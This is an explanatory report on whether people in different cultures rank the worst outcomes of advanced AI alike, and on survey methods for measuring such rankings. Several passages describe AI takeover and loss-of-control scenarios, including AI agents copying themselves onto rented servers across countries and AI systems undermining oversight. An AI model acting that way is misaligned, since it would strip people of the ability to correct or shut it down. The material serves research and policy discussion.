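# Do people across cultures agree on the worst outcomes of advanced AI?

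## The outcomes being compared and what agreement would mean

In this report, advanced AI means AI systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Writers who consider where such systems might lead describe very bad outcomes, including human extinction, permanent rule by machines or their owners, and machines that nobody can switch off. Many of these writers assume that everyone would rank such outcomes as the worst, whatever else they value.

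The assumption matters because people disagree so much about what a good future would be. According to AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, people who get along in the present world might, given far more power, want futures that the others would regard as catastrophic. A utilitarian, who judges outcomes by total wellbeing, and a Christian can both work against poverty today without sharing any picture of the year 3000. If rules for AI required a shared picture, there would be no rules, but rules against the worst outcomes might not require one.

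This reasoning underlies the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025 and more than 300 prominent people have signed. Its organisers want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", or prohibitions on AI uses and behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. They call these "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the lead organisers, as saying that if nations cannot agree on what they want from AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do".

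Not everyone accepts that people across cultures share a view of the worst outcomes. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, asks why even survival fails to unite humanity if the threat is truly existential. Dong answers that countries compete over what counts as the risk. Americans stress existential risks from the most advanced models, Europeans stress ethics and trustworthiness, and China presents AI safety as a global public good. Dong considers a unified framework for AI risk "neither achievable nor necessary". But this evidence concerns the risks that governments choose to talk about, and a European official who spends a career on algorithmic discrimination may still think extinction far worse. A proper test of whether people agree requires knowing which outcomes they are comparing, and on what scale.

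### The outcomes

Human extinction means that no human is alive and none will ever live again. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In "Conquerors", an AI takes control, decides that humans are a threat or a waste of resources, and gets rid of them by a method they do not understand. Humans also disappear in "Descendants", but the AIs give them a graceful exit, and the last people see the AIs much as proud parents see a gifted child.

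Near-extinction is a catastrophe that kills most people but leaves enough survivors to recover. For example, an AI system might release an engineered virus that kills nine in ten people, and the survivors might rebuild over several centuries. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which its author describes as low-effort and speculative, argues that a takeover by AIs with goals hostile to ours would probably kill a large fraction of people but not everyone. The author thinks moderate disagreement over the death toll should not much change what anyone does now. But whether most people die or everyone does could matter enormously to how bad the outcome is judged to be, because some ethical theories hold that extinction is bad largely because humanity loses its future.

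Under subjugation, humans survive but cannot remove or resist whoever rules them, whether that is an AI or people using one. In Tegmark's "Zookeeper" scenario, an omnipotent AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In a version with human rulers, a junta owns the only superintelligent system and uses it to foresee every revolt. Both would be examples of lock-in, a situation that the people living in it can no longer change.

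This report takes its definition of loss of control from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of task. The term covers scenarios in which one or more of these systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Humans can then no longer direct, correct or shut down the systems, whatever the systems go on to do. For example, a trading firm's AI agents might copy themselves onto rented servers in forty countries and earn enough to pay the rent. If governments could stop them only by shutting down much of the internet, this would count as loss of control even if nobody had died.

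The same assessment separates active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts cases in which people deliberately release highly autonomous systems as loss of control.

An extreme suffering outcome, often called an s-risk, is a future with suffering far beyond anything in history. A regime might keep billions of people alive to torment them, or a company might run billions of digital minds in conditions that amount to torture. The same respondent could answer very differently about these two scenarios. In a survey on 16 concerns about AI by Clearer Thinking, a research website, the suffering of AIs came clearly last. The researchers think this is probably because many people find AI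 consciousness implausible or give AIs no moral consideration.

Existential catastrophe means extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition close to the philosopher Toby Ord's. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's explanation that the destruction may be nearly complete rather than total, as when civilisation collapses for good and only minor kinds of flourishing remain. An example would be a war whose survivors' descendants never again get beyond subsistence farming. Near-extinction followed by full recovery would not qualify.

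The word "potential" makes some definitions of existential risk hard to apply. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, contrasts two definitions. The first refers to threats to the existence of our species, and anyone can check whether a species still exists. The second, which goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, refers to the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Applying it requires a view about which lives and achievements are worth having, for example when deciding whether human extinction would count if chimpanzees or AIs survived. According to Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord did not mean his focus on humanity to exclude the value of other animals or of successors to *Homo sapiens*, so it is not obvious that "Descendants" would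 be a catastrophe by his definition.

In another of Tegmark's futures, "Reversion", humanity returns to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish. If this were permanent, a person who expects most of the future's value to come from advanced technology could call it an existential catastrophe, though an Amish farmer presumably would not. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant approach in the field defines existential risk as the loss of very large quantities of value, and that it rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions (roughly, that we should maximise wellbeing, remake human beings with technology and give great weight to the far future) that do not represent most people's values. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's 2002 scheme does not count disasters as "existential" if they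 cause mass suffering but humanity survives. Greaves (2023), who finds the concept useful, still considers its meaning not completely clear in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

So existential catastrophe works badly as an item in a cross-cultural ranking. Agreeing on the worst outcomes was appealing because people wouldn't first have to agree on what is good, but what counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what is good.

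### Events and end states

The remaining items still do not belong on one list, because extinction is an end state for humanity, while loss of control is an event that could lead to different outcomes. Tegmark's scenarios show that the two are only loosely connected. The middle column below is an interpretation of Conn's summaries.

| Scenario | Control over AI | What becomes of humans |
|---|---|---|
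| Conquerors | Lost | All dead |
| Descendants | Lost or handed over | Gone, after a graceful exit |
| Zookeeper | Lost | Some alive and miserable |
| Benevolent Dictator | Lost | Alive under strict rules that most of them welcome |
| Enslaved God | Kept | Well or badly off, depending on who gives the orders |
| 1984 | Kept, since nobody builds superintelligence | Alive in a permanent surveillance state |
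| Self-destruction | Not at issue | All dead by other means, such as nuclear war |

Extinction and oppression each appear both with and without loss of control. The "Benevolent Dictator" also shows that the word "subjugation" is ambiguous. If people cannot remove that AI, they are subjugated as defined above, even if they are content. If a survey question doesn't mention that they are content, respondents will answer with a harsher regime in mind.

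Now suppose that a pollster asks two people to rank extinction, subjugation and loss of control. One of them expects runaway AI to end like "Conquerors" and puts loss of control level with extinction. The other expects a benevolent dictator and puts it near the top, as the least bad of the three. The pollster records a clash of values, when the two may agree entirely about how bad each end state would be and differ only in their forecasts. The opposite error is possible too: people with opposed values can give loss of control the same rank because they imagine different sequels. (Whether loss of control is bad in itself, even under kindly machines, is a separate question.)

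Researchers' definitions of loss of control contribute to the confusion. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) plotted twelve loss-of-control scenarios from the literature by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it would be to interrupt the harm, and then distinguished three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as their example. The strict definition therefore includes the result as well as the cause. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that even an irreversible loss of control over some systems is not necessarily catastrophic. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose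 AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025), uses a milder definition, in which humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that this wording does not imply that the loss is irreversible.

Campaigners mix causes and results as well. The launch statement of the red lines campaign, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), names engineered pandemics and loss of human control alongside systematic human rights abuses. This makes some sense for a treaty, which has to forbid the things that lead to extinction because it could not be enforced afterwards. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, describes red lines as protecting the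 survival, security and liberty of humankind, but the prohibitions it covers apply to uses and behaviours, which need definitions precise enough to test. It might be possible to define self-replication without human approval that precisely, but "power-seeking" is much harder, since an AI that acquires more computing power may just be doing what its user wanted. Two governments could therefore fully agree on the worst outcomes and still disagree about which behaviours lead to them.

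Questions about extinction have this problem too. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that most participants pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone alive and involved a great deal of suffering. Participants thought a painful extinction was worse than a painless one, though on average they tended to think both were bad. Answers about a world without humans will therefore also reflect feelings about how people die, unless the question separates the two.

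### Badness, likelihood, worry and priority

Survey respondents can rate how bad an outcome would be, how likely it is, how much it worries them, or how much should be done about it. They can rank the same outcome differently on each of these measures.

Suppose a bus driver considers four things AI might bring: human extinction, permanent mass surveillance, mass unemployment and a flood of scams. She ranks extinction as by far the worst but also the least likely. It comes third for worry, behind unemployment, which keeps her awake over her job and her daughter's, and surveillance, which she dreads somewhat. The scams only annoy her. She ranks extinction second for priority, behind unemployment, because some cheap precautions now might remove a small chance of an irreversible outcome. These rankings are consistent with one another, but if a pollster asked only about worry, extinction would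 look like a minor matter to her.

Real data show the same gaps. In one of Coleman and colleagues' American samples, 66% said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, but participants on average ranked reducing its risk sixth among eight issues for society, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk mobilised respondents least in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. This result matters to campaigners, but it is weak evidence of how bad people think extinction would be, since a person can think it the worst outcome imaginable and still find a message about it too remote to act on.

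Worry is also an imperfect measure of how bad people think an outcome is, because people who worry about one aspect of AI tend to worry about the others. Clearer Thinking ran a factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for common causes behind many answers, and found that a single factor accounted for about half of the variation across its 16 concerns. A high worry score for extinction may therefore reflect general anxiety about AI more than a considered judgement that extinction is worse than the other concerns.

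Experts can also disagree about how likely an outcome is without disagreeing about how bad it would be. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts consider loss-of-control scenarios implausible, while others take outcomes as severe as human extinction seriously. An expert who thinks AI will never be capable enough to escape human control could still consider losing control one of the worst outcomes.

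### How much agreement?

Suppose that everyone is rating badness, and rating clearly described end states. "They agree" could still mean any of these:

1. All groups regard the outcome as bad.
2. All groups place it among the worst outcomes on the list.
3. All groups put the outcomes in the same order, which is ordinal agreement.
4. All groups also agree on how much worse one outcome is than another, which is cardinal agreement.

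The demands mostly get stronger down the list, but meeting a later one doesn't always mean meeting the earlier ones. For example, two groups can rank the outcomes identically even if one group thinks some of them are not bad at all. How much dissent a group can contain and still count as agreeing is a statistical question.

Two groups can rank outcomes in the same order and still want opposite policies, because the distances between outcomes also matter. Suppose both groups score an ordinary future at 0 and extinction at −100, but the first scores subjugation at −90 and the second at −30. Now suppose someone proposes a permanent surveillance state, much like Tegmark's "1984", which both groups would count as subjugation and which would remove all risk of extinction from AI. Without it, extinction has probability *p* and the future is otherwise ordinary, so the expected score is −100*p*. The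 first group should accept the surveillance state only if *p* is above 90%, and the second if *p* is above 30%. If *p* is between those figures, the second group should accept it and the first should reject it.

Red lines require less agreement than this at first. A shared view that an outcome is among the worst, along with some agreement about what causes it, could support a ban that has few downsides. Agreeing only that the outcome is bad is not enough, since people agree that traffic deaths are bad but don't ban cars. How people rank the outcomes, and how much worse they consider one than another, begins to matter when protecting against one outcome makes another more likely. Anyone trying to defend both survival and liberty should expect that to happen eventually.

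### Which cultures?

"Across cultures" can mean between countries, between religions or between ethical theories, and each comparison groups people differently. Religions cross national borders, and many of their stories of the end, as Coleman and colleagues note, describe catastrophic but temporary upheavals, so a believer may not recognise permanent human extinction as what their tradition foretells. People who share a language and a workplace can hold different ethical theories. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, claims that many people in AI development lean towards utilitarianism, far more than the wider population does, and that some might risk human extinction for a cosmos of blissful AIs. That is a polemical claim about other people's motives, but a comparison of national averages would not reveal the sort of difference it describes.

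Differences within countries may well be larger than differences between them. In Clearer Thinking's survey, a statistical model based on demographic traits explained only 8% of the variation in people's concern about AI. Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans in 2022 and 143 Chinese participants in 2023, all recruited online, whether human extinction within a century would be good or bad. Among the Americans, 68.6% said it would be bad, 24.9% said neither good nor bad, and 6.5% said good. Among the Chinese participants, the figures were 69.9%, 21.0% and 9.1%. Samples of this size could hide a real gap of several points between the countries, and neither sample represents a whole nation. Still, the share who said "bad" differed by little more than one point between the countries, while about three in ten participants in each country did not call extinction bad.

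## How rankings are collected and compared across countries

The American and Chinese participants in Coleman and colleagues' survey judged one outcome by choosing from three answers. A ranking requires judgements about several outcomes, and researchers have at least seven ways of asking for them. All of these show the order of the outcomes, but only some also show how much worse one outcome is than another, and some work better than others for comparing countries.

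### Seven ways to ask

With a rating scale, respondents score each outcome, say from 0 for "not bad at all" to 10 for "as bad as anything could be", and researchers compare the averages. The method is quick, and researchers can ask about badness and likelihood separately. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports both ratings for 18 scenarios from American voters and AI experts. Both groups thought existential scenarios, such as the collapse of civilisation, much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but rated their impact much higher.

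Questions about "concern" usually leave open whether respondents are taking likelihood into account, according to *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of polling by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025). The reviewers also multiplied the public's average likelihood ratings by its average impact ratings from the survey of voters and experts. Extinction was among the four most severe items on impact alone, but information warfare and cyber attacks stood out instead on the combined measure.

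Ratings also have a maximum, so a respondent who has given extinction a 10 and then reads about billions of people in endless torment cannot rate the torment as worse.

A full ranking avoids the ceiling effect because respondents put all the outcomes in order. But it doesn't show how much worse they consider one outcome than another, or whether they consider any of them bad. Ranking also gets harder quickly as the list grows, since four outcomes can be ordered in 24 ways and eight in 40,320. Many people probably think about the top and bottom of a long list and fill in the middle carelessly.

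In a paired comparison, the respondent sees two outcomes and picks the worse one. People with little or no schooling can do this. With *n* outcomes there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so eight outcomes make 28 pairs. Each respondent can answer a random selection of the pairs.

To turn the choices into scores, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Every outcome *i* gets a score βᵢ, with higher scores for outcomes that people consider worse. The probability that a respondent picks *i* as worse than *j* is

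P(*i* worse than *j*) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

so the logarithm of the odds is just βᵢ − βⱼ. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the choices. Only differences between scores matter, so one outcome gets a score of 0 by convention. Suppose that 80% of respondents pick extinction over subjugation, which is odds of 4 to 1, and 60% pick subjugation over mass unemployment, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The model then predicts odds of 6 to 1, or about 86%, for extinction over mass unemployment, even if nobody compared that pair. If the real figure turned out to be 60%, the three outcomes would not fit on a single scale.

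The gap between two outcomes' scores measures how consistently people pick one as worse, not how much worse they think it is. If 99% of people pick extinction over mass unemployment, the gap will be large whether they think extinction is slightly worse or a million times worse.

Best-worst scaling gets more information from each question. The respondent sees perhaps four outcomes and picks the worst and the least bad, which shows how they would order five of the six possible pairs. A simple score for an outcome is the number of times people picked it as worst, minus the number of times they picked it as least bad, divided by the number of times they saw it. Like rankings and paired comparisons, this method gives only relative judgements, because respondents must pick a "least bad" outcome even if all four are horrific. They must also keep four descriptions in mind, which is hard if each is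 a paragraph long.

In a comparison of differences, respondents say which of two steps is larger. The two groups in the surveillance-state example above both scored an ordinary future at 0 and extinction at −100, but they scored subjugation at −90 and −30. A researcher could ask them whether the step from an ordinary future to subjugation is larger than the step from subjugation to extinction. The first group would say yes (90 against 10) and the second would say no (30 against 70). This question distinguishes the groups even though their rankings are identical, and it doesn't involve probabilities. Psychologists have asked a question of this kind about extinction, with near-extinction as the middle outcome. However, the answers show only which step is larger, not by how much, and respondents can easily mistake a question about a gap for one about its end point, especially when that end point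 is everyone's death.

Trade-off questions do measure the steps between ranks. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* describes how health researchers use them. Respondents may trade years of life, or years for different numbers of people, or they may face a "standard gamble", accepting some risk of death in return for better health. A version for AI might read: "Humanity lives under permanent subjugation. A revolt would restore ordinary life, but it might kill everyone. What is the highest risk at which you would support it?" If an ordinary future scores 0 and extinction scores −100, a person whose limit is a risk of *p* gives subjugation a score of −100*p*, so a limit of 30% gives a score of −30.

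This calculation assumes that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, and many don't. A respondent who refuses on principle to gamble with the survival of humanity will answer 0%, and the formula will score subjugation as not bad at all. Someone who doesn't mind extinction will accept any risk of it, and the resulting score of −100 is meaningless because the scale is meant to measure how bad outcomes are relative to extinction. About three in ten of Coleman and colleagues' participants did not call extinction bad, so this problem would not be rare.

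Researchers can also offer no list and let people write what they like. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to name three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Someone then has to sort such answers into categories and count them. The method has the advantage that the researcher doesn't plant ideas, but it measures what comes to mind. Dreksler and colleagues describe a survey of almost 15,000 German adults in which an open question about AI turned up few mentions of discrimination or fairness. This doesn't show that Germans think discrimination a minor evil. Likewise, an extreme suffering outcome would hardly ever appear in open answers, because few people have heard of the idea, however terrible they would find it once somebody described it to them. (Closed lists have the opposite fault of suggesting answers.)

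### From many answers to one ranking

Once several groups have ranked the same outcomes, researchers need a measure of how well the rankings match. A common choice is Kendall's coefficient of concordance:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of groups that supply a ranking and n is the number of outcomes. To get S, add up the ranks that each outcome received, subtract the average of these rank sums from each of them, square the differences and add the squares. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every outcome has the same rank sum. (Tied ranks require a correction.)

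In this invented example, three groups rank four outcomes from worst (1) to least bad (4):

| Outcome | Group A | Group B | Group C | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Subjugation | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Loss of control | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Mass unemployment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The average rank sum is 7.5, so S = 3.5² + 2.5² + 1.5² + 4.5² = 41. With m = 3 groups and n = 4 outcomes, W = 12 × 41 / (9 × 60) = 0.91. The groups disagree about which outcome is the worst, even though W is close to 1, the value for perfect agreement.

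Most of the agreement comes from the two outcomes at the bottom of the table. If the researcher drops them and keeps only extinction and subjugation, the rank sums are still 4 and 5, but S falls to 0.5 and W to 0.11. So anyone can raise W by adding outcomes that nobody thinks are among the worst. To test whether people agree on the worst outcomes, researchers would do better to report how many groups put the same outcome first, and how large the majorities for it are.

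This assumes that each group has a ranking in the first place, but a group can lack one even when all its members have one. Imagine a country with three equally large camps:

| Camp | Worst | Second | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Extinction | Subjugation | Extreme suffering |
| Second third | Subjugation | Extreme suffering | Extinction |
| Last third | Extreme suffering | Extinction | Subjugation |

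Majority preferences can form a circle. If two thirds of a country think extinction is worse than subjugation, two thirds think subjugation is worse than extreme suffering, and two thirds think extreme suffering is worse than extinction, then the country as a whole considers no outcome the worst. A pollster who asked about only one pair would find a clear majority and could wrongly conclude that the country considers one of those outcomes the worst. The Bradley-Terry model would also miss the circle, because it would give all three outcomes the same score and predict an even split on every pair when the real split is two to one.

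Real populations may never divide quite like this. Researchers can check by collecting all the pairs and publishing individual answers along with national averages.

### Why answers may not be comparable

Translation makes rankings harder to compare. The French *contrôle*, for example, often means inspection, so a hasty translation of "loss of control" might suggest that regulators have stopped checking AI systems. As a standard precaution, one translator puts the questions into the local language and another translates them back into English, so that researchers can look for differences from the original. But back-translation can miss a word that is accurate but gives respondents the wrong idea, so careful researchers also interview a few people about what they took each question to mean.

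People also differ in how they use scales. Suppose two respondents hold the same opinions. The first tends to use the ends of the scale and rates extinction 10 and mass unemployment 5. The second comes from a place where people avoid extreme answers and rates them 7 and 5. A researcher who compared the numbers would conclude that the first person considers extinction much worse than the second does.

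Measurement invariance means that people with the same opinion give the same answer, whatever country they are in. Suppose a person's real opinion of how bad an outcome is has the value *t*, and answers in a given country equal *a* + *b* × *t*. If *a* and *b* are the same in all countries, researchers can compare averages. If only *b* is the same, they can compare the distances between outcomes but not the averages. If neither is the same, comparing the numbers across countries means little, although the answers still rank the outcomes correctly within each country as long as *b* is positive.

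Rankings and paired comparisons are much safer than ratings when people in different countries use rating scales differently. But they don't help if people interpret a single item differently. If people in one country read "subjugation" as ordinary dictatorship and people in another read it as slavery, their rankings will differ for reasons unrelated to values.

Researchers normally test for invariance by asking several questions about the same thing and checking whether the answers are related to one another in the same way in each country. This test can't be done with a single question, and single questions were more common than measures built from several questions (65% to 35%) in a database of AI surveys that Dreksler and colleagues analysed.

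Sampling also makes countries harder to compare. Of the 112 studies in the database with sampling information, 43% used online samples without quotas or adjustments, and only 18% used probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. An online sample in a poor country may consist mostly of young, educated city-dwellers, whose views might be closer to those of similar people in Berlin than to those of older people in their own country. Online samples from two countries could therefore agree even if the wider populations disagree.

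Some people answer surveys carelessly or for fun. Dreksler and colleagues cite research by the Pew Research Center in which 4–7% of respondents from self-selected online panels gave bogus answers that were biased towards the positive. They also cite a poll in which 6% of people claimed to know "a great deal" about a political candidate the pollsters had invented. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a write-up of a survey of 300 Americans, reports that some participants did not take all the questions seriously and that some answers were contradictory.

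A few per cent of bad answers make little difference to a majority, but they could make up a large part of a small minority, such as the participants in Coleman and colleagues' survey who said that human extinction would be good. Some of those participants surely meant it, but the gap between the American and Chinese figures is too small to safely base a theory on.

Political caution probably affects answers about some outcomes more than others. Saying that extinction would be terrible is unlikely to get anyone into trouble, but a person who lives under heavy surveillance may hesitate to tell a stranger that permanent surveillance is among the worst things that could happen. The survey would then understate how bad people think subjugation is, especially in countries where they have the most experience of it.

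List experiments partly address people's reluctance to admit sensitive views. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with, while the other half see the same four plus the sensitive one. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to admit it. The method requires a much larger sample than asking directly, and researchers can't learn any individual's view from it.

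Many respondents may have no opinion until someone asks for one. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a survey of 395 American online workers that a research intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism ran in July 2018. In the comments, 49 participants volunteered that they rarely or never think about human extinction, and about 94 called the survey thought-provoking or something similar. Yet when participants rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how confident they were in their estimates of the risk, the most common answer was 100.

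Such confidence is surprising, given how unstable the estimates are. According to the same write-up, an earlier researcher asked two samples of over 200 people an identically worded question about extinction within 50 years, and the median answer was 1% in one sample and 0.00001% in the other. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* lists avoiding thoughts about mortality as one reason people don't engage with extinction, which would help explain why so few have a settled view before they are asked. A "don't know" option lets people report that they have no view, but only 11% of the questions in Dreksler and colleagues' database included one.

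### How much the wording matters

The 2018 survey tested whether wording affected people's answers. Some participants estimated the chance that humans will "go extinct" and others the chance that humans will "be wiped out". Their answers did not differ significantly. The pooled medians were 1% for the next 50 years, 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500 years.

This is mildly reassuring, but the test concerned likelihood, not badness. "Wiped out" suggests that something kills people, while a species can also go extinct through falling birth rates. Coleman and colleagues' participants thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, so people might well judge badness differently depending on which phrase they read. The test also used only one language, so it doesn't show what happens when translators have to choose between equivalents of the two phrases.

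The answer format may affect results more than the wording of the question. The write-up of a 2018 survey compares its results with those of a 2013 survey of 2,073 people in four English-speaking countries. In 2013, 24% put the chance of extinction within a century at 50% or more, compared with 13% in 2018. The earlier survey offered a list of options, the lowest of which was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", whereas the later one let people type any number. The samples and dates also differed, so the format can't explain the whole difference.

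Research on health shows that wording can change how bad people judge an outcome to be. Researchers give each health condition a "disability weight" from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death), based on the public's reactions to short descriptions. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* reports that after researchers revised some descriptions from an earlier round, the weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215, and the weight for a treated spinal cord injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296. Yet across all the conditions common to both rounds, the old and new weights had a correlation of 0.992, where 1 would be a perfect match. A survey's results can therefore be extremely stable overall even when the place of a particular item depends on a sentence or two. This is a serious worry for anyone who wants to know whether people rank extinction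 or subjugation as worst.

Surveys would do best to avoid the phrase "existential risk". There seems to be no published study of what laypeople take it to mean, and even specialists use it loosely. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* notes that people often say "existential risk" when they mean the risk of extinction specifically. It also discusses a paper on pandemics whose authors assumed that each pandemic of a certain kind had a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk", which could mean causing extinction or causing some risk of extinction. Members of the public might reasonably take the phrase to mean social collapse or a threat to their own country. If a pollster asked people in ten countries to rank "existential risk" against other outcomes, the pollster could not tell which outcome each person had in mind.

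### Two precedents

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reported what was then the largest cross-cultural study of sacrificial dilemmas, which ask when it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save several. The researchers presented three of these dilemmas, in ten languages, to 70,000 website visitors and included only countries where at least 200 people answered all three. In each dilemma, a runaway railway car is about to kill five people, and a man can save them by causing one other person's death. In "Switch", he diverts the car to a side track where one person stands. In "Loop", the side track leads back towards the five, and the car stops only because it hits the one person. In "Footbridge", he has to push a large person off a bridge into the car's path.

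In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice one person in Switch (81% on average across countries), then in Loop (72%), then in Footbridge (51%). If each country counts as one ranking, Kendall's W is 1.

Countries agreed less on the strength of the preference than on the order. The gap between Switch and Loop was small and looked much the same in every country with a large enough sample. The gap between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as large on average, and it varied more among the countries with larger samples, which suggests that the variation is not just noise. Since support for pushing the person averaged 51% and countries differed this much, majorities in some countries almost certainly favour pushing while majorities in others oppose it. Countries can therefore rank the three scenarios in the same order and still reach opposite verdicts on what the man should do.

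Small samples can also make countries appear to disagree. Awad and colleagues describe an earlier project in 19 countries, in which Switch was significantly more acceptable than Loop in only 11. The difference was in the same direction but not significant in six countries, and in the opposite direction but not significant in two. The median sample per scenario was 149 people in the 11 countries, 59 in the six and 39 in the two. A reader of the earlier project could have concluded that cultures disagree about the order, when some of the samples were too small.

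Social pressure may explain some of the variation between countries. Willingness to sacrifice was higher in countries where people can easily leave old friends and make new ones, with correlations of 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. The researchers suggest that people who can't easily replace their friends are more careful not to hold or express views that make them seem untrustworthy. If so, answers about AI could vary for the same reason.

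The sample was far from representative. Of the roughly 20,000 participants who gave their details, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. A more basic limitation for this report is that participants judged what someone should do, not how bad each outcome was. Their answers differed across the three dilemmas, even though in each one person dies if the man acts and five die if he doesn't. People care how deaths come about, and would probably also care how an AI catastrophe comes about, which makes it harder to find out what they think of the outcome itself.

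Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, came closer to asking about outcomes themselves. They wanted disability weights for 220 health states, and critics had argued that such weights must vary between cultures. Interviewers visited homes in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania and telephoned people in the United States, reaching 13,902 adults in all. Another 16,328 people from 167 countries took part online. Respondents read short descriptions of two people in different health states and picked the healthier one. Those in the household surveys each judged 15 random pairs from a pool of 108 states.

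The team then turned almost 380,000 choices into scores with a probit model, which is similar to Bradley-Terry but uses a normal curve in place of the exponential formula. They did this for each survey separately and for all of them combined. Each survey's scores correlated with the combined scores at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. The Bangladeshi answers were also the noisiest, and noise lowers a correlation even when people's values are the same. The online respondents, 93% of whom had higher education, agreed closely with people on the Tanzanian island of Pemba, where 35% had no schooling (a correlation of 0.89).

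These correlations reflect the spacing of the scores as well as their order, so the countries shared more than a ranking. But the spacing comes from how consistently people choose, as explained above. To relate the scores to death, the researchers had to ask people to compare life-saving programmes with programmes that prevent illness, and they asked these questions only online. Salomon and colleagues say they therefore can't tell whether people in different countries make similar trade-offs between fatal and non-fatal outcomes. Choosing between extinction and subjugation involves this kind of trade-off.

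Another reason not to expect the same level of agreement about AI is that the respondents judged only health, not how well a person's life was going. The researchers think this narrow question may have helped produce the agreement. Blindness, for example, might be an equal loss of health everywhere but a greater misfortune where blind people have no support. No similarly narrow question exists for the future of humanity.

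The health states also ranged from mild hearing loss to severe multiple sclerosis, which makes agreement easy, as it was in the invented table with mass unemployment at the bottom. The two worst states were acute schizophrenia, with a weight of 0.76 (uncertainty interval 0.57 to 0.89), and severe multiple sclerosis, with a weight of 0.71 (0.52 to 0.86). These intervals overlap so much that, even after all those comparisons, it is not clear which state people consider worse.

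### A direct test

A study of whether people agree on the worst outcomes of advanced AI could borrow most of its method from the health research. It would ask about end states and exclude events such as loss of control, whose consequences respondents would have to guess. Eight might be enough: a painless extinction, a violent extinction, near-extinction followed by recovery, permanent rule by an AI over contented people, permanent rule by an AI over miserable people, permanent rule by a human junta, an extreme suffering outcome, and permanent mass unemployment in an otherwise ordinary world. The descriptions would be about the same length and cover the same points, such as how many people are alive, how they live, how much they suffer, what they can decide for themselves and whether any of this can change. Respondents would treat each state as certain, so that their answers don't depend on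 how likely they think it is.

It would be worth naming AI as the cause in only half of the descriptions, because people might judge a tyranny to be worse, or better, when the tyrant is a machine. Salomon and colleagues similarly suspect that the weights for drug addiction were too high partly because those descriptions named the cause, which may have invited moral disapproval.

Eight states make 28 pairs. If 2,000 people in each country judged 15 pairs each, every pair would get about 1,070 judgements per country, for a margin of error of roughly three percentage points in a good random sample. Surveys on this scale are feasible. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) drew on respondents in four European countries. Comparing pairs doesn't show whether people consider either outcome bad, so each respondent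 would also rate each state as good, bad, neither or "don't know". A smaller group could answer questions about differences and trade-offs.

The researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as agreement. A strict criterion would require a majority in every country to consider the same state worse than each of the others. A looser one would require only that the same three states rank as the worst in every country, in any order. The researchers would also publish the individual answers, so that others could look for cycles and for minorities hidden by the national averages.

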